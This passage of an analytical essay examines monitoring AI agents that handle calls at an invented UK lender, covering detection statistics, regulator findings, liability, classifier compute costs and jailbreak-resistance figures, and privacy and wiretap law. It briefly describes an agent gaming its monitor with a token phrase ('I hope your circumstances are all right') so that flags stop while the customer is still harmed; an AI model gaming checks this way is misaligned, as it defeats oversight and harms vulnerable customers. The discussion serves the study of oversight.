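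All these calculations assume that the human verdict is correct. Rao and colleagues list a lack of ground truth (reliable correct answers to compare a system with) among the main barriers to monitoring. One paper they cite says that such answers are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" once a system is in use. A reviewer at the lender who finds every real case but wrongly faults one sound call in 200 would report a prevalence of 1%, twice the true figure. Human reviewers, like software, need extremely high specificity when shortfalls are rare. The lender should have a second person independently review every call the first reviewer faults, plus some the first reviewer passes.

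The right answer on affordability may not exist on the day of the call. It may appear in the account records three months later, when the plan fails, or it may never appear.

### What it means to find nothing

A firm whose reviewers find no missed cases will be tempted to report that there are none. The rule of three, which also gave the limit on missed sessions in the Ash pilot, sets the most that such a result can support. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no cases in n random checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

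(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left-hand side is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so p is about 3/n.

Suppose the lender's reviewers check 200 random unflagged calls a day for 15 days and find no missed vulnerability in the 3,000 calls. The true rate of missed cases among unflagged calls could still be 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The lender has 9,761 unflagged calls a day, so it could be missing about ten vulnerable customers daily. Its monitor catches 40 a day, so the checks can't show that its recall is above 80%. To show that the monitor misses no more than one customer a day, the lender would need about 29,000 checks with no misses, which would take nearly five months at the same pace.

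The upper limit of ten customers a day after 3,000 checks holds only if reviewers recognise every case and the agent and the monitor stayed the same throughout. If reviewers recognise 80% of cases, the limit rises to 12. If the lender updated the agent after the tenth day, only the last 1,000 checks apply to the new version, and the limit for that version is 29 a day.

The same arithmetic is useful for assessing a supplier's claims. A system that missed no cases in a pilot of 300 conversations could still have missed cases in 1% of all conversations, which for this lender would be 100 customers a day.

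A very small firm may be able to check every conversation. If a credit union reviews all of its 20 conversations a day and finds nothing wrong in a month of about 440, it can conclude that the month had no problems, provided its reviewers are good. It needs the rule of three only to predict the next month, when the problem rate could still be as high as 0.7%.

### Whether a control works

A control is anything meant to prevent or catch shortfalls, such as a live monitor that prompts the agent. Its log can show that it sent 239 prompts on Tuesday and that the agent asked a question after most of them. But perhaps 199 of those prompts were unnecessary because the agent would have asked anyway. To prove that the control works, the lender has to show what would have happened without it.

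Planted cases, as in mystery shopping, are the quickest test. If a tester, or software that plays a customer, mentions a death or an illness at a known turn, the lender can see whether the monitor detected the remark, whether the prompt arrived in time and whether the agent followed it. A few planted calls a day also reveal a broken monitor, which could otherwise be mistaken for a working one on a day without shortfalls. By the rule of three, a monitor that catches all of 30 planted cases may still miss one in ten of that kind. Planted cases also include only the kinds of remark that somebody thought of.

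Real calls give better evidence of the size of the effect. Suppose the control should cut missed vulnerabilities from 0.5% of calls to 0.1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the usual 5% significance level, the lender needs about 2,900 randomly selected, human-checked calls from before the change and as many from after it. Live flags can't replace this sample, because they record when the agent seemed about to fail but not whether the call ended well. Automated review of finished calls can help, but if it uses the same model as the live monitor, both may miss the same remarks, and the control may wrongly appear to have succeeded.

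The FCA's July 2026 review of outcomes monitoring gives two examples of good practice, in which firms checked their software against different kinds of evidence. One firm piloted an AI tool that judges whether customer communications might confuse or mislead people. It ran the tool on a handful of communications that it had already tested on people, and reported a high average match. A sample that small provides little evidence about rare failures. Another firm found that its software was putting some customers' payments in the wrong category, for instance by failing to recognise gambling consistently. It compared sample transactions with external reference data, changed its rules, and recorded a 12.8% improvement in accuracy. This is stronger evidence because neither the software nor the firm's own reviewers supplied the correct answers, but comparable external data seldom exists for conversations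 about vulnerability.

Firms also tend to review their own work. Someone at a NIST workshop asked how anyone can trust internal compliance monitoring when there are so many compliance failures. At Lloyds, an outside firm found widespread failings in cases that three rounds of internal review had mostly graded as fair. An occasional outside check of a few dozen calls, including some that both the software and the staff had passed, would cost the lender little and be hard for critics to dismiss.

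### Whether a remedy improved outcomes

Suppose the lender rewrites its agent's instructions on bereavement and the daily flags fall from 239 to 200. The agent may now handle almost every case properly, since the 199 false alarms would remain even if all the real ones disappeared. But flags could also fall to about 200 while the agent still misses 50 customers a day, if the new wording makes the monitor wrongly flag 1.6% of sound calls instead of 2%. Flags will also fall after an unusually bad week, whatever the lender does.

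The lender can run one unchanged version of the monitor over transcripts from before and after the remedy, so that a change in the monitor isn't mistaken for an improvement in the agent. It can also introduce the new instructions on a random half of calls first. It needs to check customers' results as well as the agent's behaviour. Attendees at NIST's workshops raised Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once it becomes a target. An agent instructed to mention circumstances on every call may say "I hope your circumstances are all right" and carry on. The monitor would then stop flagging the calls, even though the widow would still be paying £80 a month that she can't afford.

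The FCA's July review draws on a survey of 56 firms, board reports, and firms' answers to requests for information. The regulator writes that data and metrics do not by themselves prove that customers are doing well. It expects each firm to know what its figures mean, use them to spot risks, act on what it finds, and check whether the action helped.

Some firms fell short because they relied on lagging indicators or kept incomplete audit trails. One said it monitored, among other things, a redesign of its customer onboarding, but it did not consistently show which information it had considered, where anyone had challenged it, what it had decided or whether the decision had helped. The firm had already noted in its own reporting that it should keep better records. Another firm combined all its results for vulnerable customers, explaining that it had too few to separate them by driver of vulnerability.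 The combined average could improve while bereaved customers fared worse.

In the review, the FCA found that firms often agreed remedies without testing whether they had worked. The evidence was stronger where firms checked whether repeat contacts, avoidable effort for customers and unresolved cases had fallen. The FCA also said that a new tool or checklist does not necessarily show better outcomes, and suggested that smaller firms define the improvement they want and then check sample files for it. The invented lender could decide beforehand that the new instructions should halve the share of bereaved customers whose plans fail within three months, so that it can't later claim a fall of a tenth was what it had hoped for.

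In its examples of good practice, the FCA review accepts weaker evidence than a scientist would. One firm had complaints about delays when customers posted identity documents to complete a withdrawal. It piloted a new way of checking identity and reported a 5% improvement in pass rates for anti-money-laundering checks and 20% for bank verification. That probably means fewer customers had to post documents, but pass rates don't measure how long customers waited. The FCA also says only that "some" or "many" firms had each weakness, so the review is a better guide to what supervisors look for than to how common the problems are.

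Rao and colleagues' evidence has a similar limit. NIST reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and experts from more than ten federal agencies. The report sorts what people said into gaps, barriers and open questions but does not measure how many companies face each one. Its findings are interesting mainly because the complaints are so basic. Participants asked whether anyone had established baselines, how large a deviation should trigger action, and what to do about an anomaly. One called recording the uncertainty in monitoring results "extremely important" and said that people ignore it.

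### What the FCA has published on AI

On 19 October, the FCA published the examples it had promised of good and poor practice in firms' use of AI. *AI in financial services* (2026) draws on supervision, contact with the industry and schemes including AI Live Testing. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), the publication has 20 brief case studies and creates no new requirements. The FCA describes the examples as illustrative and expects them to change as practice develops.

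The National Law Review reports that some firms had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving uses of AI, which left gaps in auditability and documentation. Others accepted their suppliers' assurances without testing them, although a firm remains accountable for the AI services it buys. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) highlights a warning against relying too heavily on language models to identify signs of vulnerability without suitable testing and safeguards, which applies directly to the lender's monitor. It also notes the FCA's concern that manual review can give a false sense of comfort while the underlying problems remain. The fact that a firm uses software or human reviewers therefore doesn't show that its choice is the better one.

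The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes a firm that kept a live list of vulnerability signals, which its chatbot used to flag customers who might need a human adviser. Such a list makes it easy to explain why the chatbot flagged a customer, but it doesn't show how many customers gave signs that weren't on the list. The firm would still need people to check some unflagged conversations. The Paypers also reports that other firms did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed.

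AI Live Testing should eventually provide stronger evidence. The first group of firms included Gain Credit, NatWest, Monzo and Santander, and live monitoring was among the questions for the tests (FCA, 2025). In April, the FCA (2026) added eight firms, whose tests are due to finish by the end of the year. But the FCA has not yet published an evaluation, and the October examples are the only findings from the tests it has made public. *FS25/5* (FCA, 2025) summarises 67 responses to the original proposal, so it covers how the scheme should work, not what it found. The 2027 evaluation will be far more useful if it reports recall, false-alarm rates and customer outcomes, and compares live monitoring with later review of the same conversations.

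### When a flag shows that the firm knew

The records that help the lender answer one customer's complaint can also help another customer sue it. If the monitor flagged the bereaved customer's call at 3 pm and nobody opened the flag before the lender took her payment, the log shows that the lender had the information 18 hours before the harm. The Raines use hundreds of flagged messages in much the same way in their complaint against OpenAI. The lender might reply that no person had seen the flag, and a court might accept that, but the argument is awkward because the lender bought the software to notice such things.

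How much flags prove depends on how reliable they are and how many there are. At 17% precision, a single unread flag gives the lender reason to look at a call and not much more. With all 239 flags, the lender can be practically certain that some of those customers needed help, even though it doesn't know which ones. If it also has confirmed cases and a chart of bereavement flags rising for six weeks, it will struggle to say that it didn't know about the problem.

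Deciding not to look is a poor plan for a UK financial firm, because the Consumer Duty requires it to monitor outcomes and to be able to identify customers it has harmed. A lender that doesn't look has therefore broken a rule, regardless of what it would have found. Some lawyers and managers will still conclude that not looking is safer. Rao and colleagues report a workshop comment that some organisations have reasons to keep "socially useful, but personally disfavorable information" from coming out.

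Ignorance also doesn't always protect a company from the customer's claim. Air Canada lost because it had failed to take reasonable care over its chatbot's accuracy, and Moffatt did not have to prove that anyone at the airline knew the answer was wrong. Even where knowledge matters, English law recognises "blind-eye knowledge". In *The Star Sea* (2001), a marine insurance case, the House of Lords described this as suspecting that certain facts exist and deliberately deciding to avoid confirming them. Carelessness alone isn't enough, but an email suggesting that the lender turn off its vulnerability monitor because the results might be embarrassing would be strong evidence of blind-eye knowledge.

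Regulators may also come to expect more from the log. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA will extend its existing rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near-misses. Blocking the same unauthorised payment 300 times in an afternoon might qualify, though a single prompt to an agent that had missed a question would be unlikely to. Without a live monitor to block them, those 300 payments would have gone through, and the firm would have had to explain them.

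The lender's best protection is a record of sensible decisions about its flags. Staff who dismiss a flag should briefly note the reason, such as "death ten years ago, not relevant". If they can read only 200 of the 239 flags, the lender should decide in advance which ones to leave unread and record why. It should then have someone check a random few of the remaining 39 each day, because at the usual precision six or seven of them involve customers the agent has failed.

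## Cost, privacy and the law on listening to every conversation

Critics of checking every conversation say it costs too much and intrudes too far on customers who only called about a bill. The costs are computing, storage and staff time, which differ greatly in size.

### What live checks add to the computing bill

Critics usually quote the cost of Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers, which check what people ask its Claude models and what the models reply. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated this cost by counting the tokens (words or parts of words) that the classifiers would read and write for 1,000 random exchanges from real traffic. The checks added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design. These classifiers produced little more than a score. A monitor that reasons in words before reaching a verdict costs more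 because it writes many more tokens.

That figure is now out of date. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the earlier design with three later ones and reports people's attempts to break each one.

| Design | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on the request and the reply | 100 | 19 |
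| One check that reads the reply together with the request | 150 | 9 |
| A small classifier on everything, and a larger one on whatever it flags | 28 | 9 |
| A probe on everything, and a classifier on whatever it flags | 3.5 | 5 |

A probe is a simple formula that reads the model's internal calculations as it writes, so it adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model. In a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of that traffic to the classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of queries. If the earlier design added 23.7% to the running cost, the newest adds about 0.8%, which is close to the estimate of about 1% that Srikumar and Nguyen cite.

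The saving comes from how rarely the expensive check runs. If the first check costs a, the second costs b and the first passes on a share e of the traffic, then

cost = a + eb

The small classifier cost about a third as much as the larger one and passed on about 10% of traffic to it. Together they therefore cost 1/3 + 0.1, or about 0.43 times as much as running the larger classifier on everything. Replacing the small classifier with a nearly free probe that passes on 5.5% of traffic lowers that figure to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the cost of the two classifiers.

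The invented lender's overhead may be higher. A probe needs access to the inside of the agent's model, which a firm that rents a model usually lacks. With the two classifiers instead, the same arithmetic gives an overhead of about 7%. Anthropic's system looks for requests for help with weapons, which are rare. Signs of vulnerability are more common, so more of the lender's calls would go to the expensive check. And if the lender's agent runs on a small, cheap model, the same monitor will add a larger percentage to the cost.

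Monitors that assess an agent's actions can still be expensive. *Exstill* reports that OpenAI checks for misaligned behaviour whenever customers' versions of its Astra model use tools, and that OpenAI describes the computing cost as significant.

Live checks can also cost more than later ones because the monitor rereads the conversation. Suppose a call has 16 turns of 50 words each, and the agent speaks first. An overnight check reads the 800 words once. A live monitor that reads the whole transcript so far after each of the agent's eight replies reads 3,200 words, four times as many. Software can avoid most of the extra work by storing its calculations for the earlier turns, and Cunningham and colleagues use this method to check replies continuously.

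### Storage and staff time

Storing the calls is cheap. Standard telephone audio takes up 8,000 bytes a second, so if the lender's calls average ten minutes, 10,000 calls a day will fill 48 gigabytes. A year's recordings come to about 17.5 terabytes, which would fit on one large hard disk, and the transcripts take up far less. Securing the recordings, searching them and deleting them on time will cost more than the disk.

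Srikumar and Nguyen call the cost of logging impractical, but they mean a different expense, that of a bank recording every model call, reasoning step, tool use and exchange between agents. They recommend keeping logs at a useful level of detail instead. For the lender, that could mean logging the conversation, the agent's requests to other software and the monitor's flags, but not the reasoning behind every sentence.

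Staff time is probably the largest cost. The table is based on guesses of five minutes to check a flag and fifteen minutes to review a whole call.

| Daily work | Staff hours | Missed vulnerabilities found | Hours for each one found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check all 239 flags | 20 | 40 | 0.5 |
| Review 200 random calls | 50 | 0.8 | 62.5 |

Reviewing all 10,000 calls by hand would take 2,500 hours a day, which is too expensive. Cost is a much weaker objection when software monitors every call and people check only what it flags. The lender also needs the random sample, even though it looks expensive by comparison, to measure the monitor's errors and find faults that nobody expected.

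The result depends heavily on the figure of five minutes per flag. A reviewer can work that fast only by going straight to the passage the monitor picked out. If each flag takes more than about 12.5 minutes, reviewing the flags takes more staff time than reviewing the sample. In the study by Singh and colleagues, reviewers spent roughly half an hour on each conversation.

Reviewing flags live also requires staff who are free when each flag appears. Suppose flags arrive at random over a 12-hour day, about 20 an hour. With two people on duty, the standard queueing formula for call centres gives an average wait of 11 minutes, much too long for the bereaved customer. With four, the average falls to about 13 seconds, but the lender pays for 48 hours of staff time to do 20 hours of work. Overnight review avoids this expense, as does a live monitor that prompts the agent without involving staff.

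### When a flag becomes health data

The agent has to process every word the customer says to answer her, so a monitor adds little intrusion by reading the same words. It intrudes more when it labels her, because staff can search for a note that she may be ill, and the note may stay on her account for years.

UK and EU data protection law gives extra protection to special category data, which includes data about health, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. A recording in which a customer mentions her cancer contains health data even if nobody analyses it. Information about a person's finances, bereavement or job loss is not special category data.

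Inferences are harder to classify. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, says in *What is special category data?* that an inference counts as special category data if the firm intends to infer something about one of the special categories, or to treat the person differently because of such an inference, regardless of how confident the firm is. A monitor that looks for signs of depression therefore creates health data even when its flags are wrong, as most of the lender's are.

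By this test, "bereavement mentioned, agent did not ask" is probably ordinary personal data, while "possible depression" is health data. "Distressed" could be either, depending on whether the lender means upset or unwell. If the monitor flags the man who wants his calls before four as a possible victim of a controlling partner, it may also record an alleged crime, and the law has separate rules for such records.

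EU law may protect more inferences than the ICO's test does. In 2022 the EU Court of Justice held that data that indirectly reveal a person's sexual orientation are special category data, and its ruling did not depend on whether anyone intended to draw the inference.

### Lawful basis, notice and retention

The lender needs a lawful basis to process any personal data. For monitoring, it could probably rely on its legitimate interests or, where the Consumer Duty requires the check, on a legal obligation. To process health data, it must also meet a condition in Article 9 of the GDPR.

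Explicit consent is one such condition, but it is poorly suited to these calls. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a report on AI agents, warns that explicit consent may be difficult to obtain unless people have a genuine choice. A customer in arrears has to deal with her lender, and it would be alarming to be asked at the start of the call for consent to look for signs of mental illness.

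The more promising condition is substantial public interest. The ICO's *What are the rules on special category data?* explains that a UK firm relying on this condition must also meet one of a list of further conditions. One of these in the Data Protection Act 2018 allows a firm to protect the finances of adults who are less able to protect themselves because of illness, injury or disability. It applies only where the firm has a good reason not to ask for consent, such as that asking would defeat the purpose. It fits a monitor that helps vulnerable customers, but it would not cover using the same flags to decide whom to chase for payment.

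Stricter rules apply if software alone makes a decision that significantly affects the customer. Under the draft guidance in the ICO's *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (automated decision-making), such a decision can use health data only if the customer has given explicit consent, a contract makes the decision necessary, or the law requires or authorises it. The last two grounds also need a substantial public interest condition. A prompt to ask one more question is unlikely to count as a significant decision. Automatically refusing a repayment plan because the customer seems mentally ill might well count, so a person should make that decision.

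These rules may still change. The consultation on the draft ran until 29 May 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*. In August, Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) described the ICO's code on AI as unfinished, with separate guidance on agents still to come. The report on agents gives only the ICO's early views, according to the title of Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*.

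In the meantime, according to the ICO's report on agents, firms remain responsible for what their agents do with personal data. They should tell people if a system may infer and use special category data, and they must assess the impact on privacy in advance where the risk is high. The bereaved customer wouldn't learn from "We record calls for training purposes" that software will look for signs of illness in what she says. The ICO mentions both live and retrospective review as ways to hold agents to account, without preferring either. It doubts whether firms will be able to monitor a growing number of agents effectively.

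The law sets no fixed retention period, but the lender may keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires, and must be able to justify the period. It has good reasons to keep some records for years, since customers can generally take a complaint to the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service up to six years after the event. That doesn't justify keeping every flag for six years, particularly flags that a reviewer has found to be wrong.

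### Emotion in the voice

A monitor can also analyse how the customer sounds, for example by detecting a shaking voice or a long pause before "yes". The ICO distrusts this kind of analysis. In the ICO's *Immature biometric technologies could be discriminating against people* (2022), deputy commissioner Stephen Bonner said of products marketed as reading emotions, "They may not work yet, or indeed ever." He was concerned that they could lead to discrimination, and the ICO had not yet seen one that met data protection requirements. Detectors have improved since 2022, but the ICO's 2025 strategy, *Where we will focus*, still calls the underlying science "highly contested".

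The ICO's 2022 examples include sentiment analysis, which often works on text, so a lender can't assume that reading only the transcript removes the regulator's concerns. Still, a reviewer can more easily check a system's finding that a customer said her husband had died than its guess, from the pitch of her voice, that she is grieving.

The EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about their bodies or behaviour, such as the sound of a voice. Software that infers sadness from a customer's tone of voice falls within the definition, but software that analyses only a transcript does not.

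The EU AI Act allows emotion recognition on customers' voices, but it classes such systems as high-risk and requires firms to tell the people exposed to them. The main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Act bans inferring emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A lender with EU operations that analyses tone would therefore have to stop analysing its own employees' voices when the AI agent hands a call over to them.

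### Why timing matters in US wiretap law

In the United States, the timing of monitoring can affect whether it is lawful. Federal law generally allows someone to intercept a call if one party consents, but California and some other states require everyone's consent. One part of the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) applies to anyone who reads or learns the contents of a communication "while the same is in transit". Courts have interpreted intercepting a call to mean acquiring its contents while it is being transmitted.

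A supplier that analyses a call live clearly meets the timing requirement for interception under the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA). A supplier that receives nothing until a transcript arrives the next morning has a good argument that it intercepted nothing. But later review is not a complete defence, because CIPA separately prohibits recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent, and a supplier may capture the call live to produce the overnight transcript.

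The law also exempts the parties to a conversation. California's courts have distinguished a man who taped his own call from a woman who secretly listened to other people's call at the request of one of them. AI suppliers say they are like the tape recorder, a tool of the company the customer called. Some judges accept this argument unless the supplier uses the data for itself, while others reject it if the supplier merely could.

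In *Ambriz v. Google*, callers sued over a Google customer service product. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) explains that the product can talk to customers itself or support human agents. The judge had dismissed an earlier version of the claim because of an exemption for telephone companies and their agents (Top Class Actions, 2025), but on 10 February 2025 she refused to dismiss the amended version. Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) highlights her use of the capability test. Google argued that its contracts prohibited it from using the data without its customers' permission, but the judge held that it was still capable of using it (National Law Review).

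*Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, concerned a voice agent that takes restaurant orders. Eliza Taylor called a Domino's and gave her name, address and card number, believing that only Domino's was on the line. She alleged that ConverseNow had routed her call through its own servers and used such calls to improve its products. ConverseNow argued that callers have no privacy interest in a pizza order. On 11 August, Judge Susan Illston adopted the capability test and let the claims proceed, including one for recording a confidential conversation.

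Both rulings came at a stage when judges assume the alleged facts are true and decide only whether they would amount to a plausible claim, so neither established that a company broke the law. MLex's *ConverseNow settles proposed privacy class action in US over AI agents* (2026) reported in June that ConverseNow had agreed to settle, so that case will probably never produce a verdict. No final decision in *Ambriz* appears to have been published.

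Other rulings point in both directions. Judge Illston cited *Gladstone v. Amazon Web Services* (2024), in which another court let a Capital One customer sue over Amazon software that recorded and analysed her calls to the bank. That is close to the lender's situation. Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (August 2026) reported that a judge had allowed claims of live interception against a transcription company to proceed. But a San Francisco court ruled for the telephone provider Dialpad because its AI was part of its telephone service, according to *S.F. Court Rejects Claims That Dialpad's AI Enhancements Violate Wiretapping Law* by Keker, Van Nest & Peters, which represented Dialpad. Aiello's *The Collapse of Capability Theory* contrasts *Ambriz* with *Popa v. Microsoft*, in which a federal appeals court held that routine website tracking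 had caused no actual harm. But a website visit is very different from a telephone call about debt, so *Popa* may not help a lender much.

Even an uncertain claim can be worth settling, because CIPA allows damages of $5,000 for each violation. A day of 10,000 calls could in theory bring $50 million in damages. A lender with Californian customers would be wise to say at the start of each call that an outside company's software will listen to and analyse it, and to offer another way to get in touch.

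### Ways to monitor less intrusively

The lender can reduce the intrusion without giving up monitoring. Each of these designs also gives something up.

| Design | What it reduces | What the lender gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse text only | Guesses about emotion from the customer's voice | Clues such as a long pause or tears |
| Run the monitor on the lender's own computers | Outside companies' access to calls | The largest commercial models, and the convenience of renting |
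| Delete records early | The harm from a leak, and the temptation to reuse the data | The chance to search old calls for a newly discovered fault |
| Check only high-risk calls live | Computing, staff time and the number of customers affected | Prompt help for vulnerable customers in other calls |

Text-only analysis loses little at present because the evidence that software can detect emotion from a voice is weak. The lender should still keep the recording for a while so that a person can check the transcript against it.

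Running the monitor in-house addresses the capability test because no supplier receives the data. It may not reduce accuracy much. The small open model that Yang and colleagues trained to detect broken rules had higher recall than GPT-5 in their tests. The lender still has duties under data protection law, however, and in-house monitoring makes less difference if another company's agent already handles the call.

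The lender can set a different retention limit for each kind of record. It might delete a false flag within days of a reviewer's decision, keep recordings for a few months, and keep confirmed failures and their evidence until the deadline for complaints has passed. It can also word its flags to describe the agent's conduct, such as "did not ask about circumstances after turn 4", instead of the customer's supposed condition. The monitor may still process health data to produce that flag, but anyone who later opens the account will learn less about her.

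Limiting live checks to arrears calls would cut the conversations analysed live from 10,000 to 1,000 and the daily flags from 239 to 51. At five minutes per flag, reviewing them would take just over four hours a day instead of about 20, but the monitor would find eight fewer missed vulnerabilities a day. An overnight check of the remaining calls, limited to the most serious failures, could still find some of those vulnerabilities.
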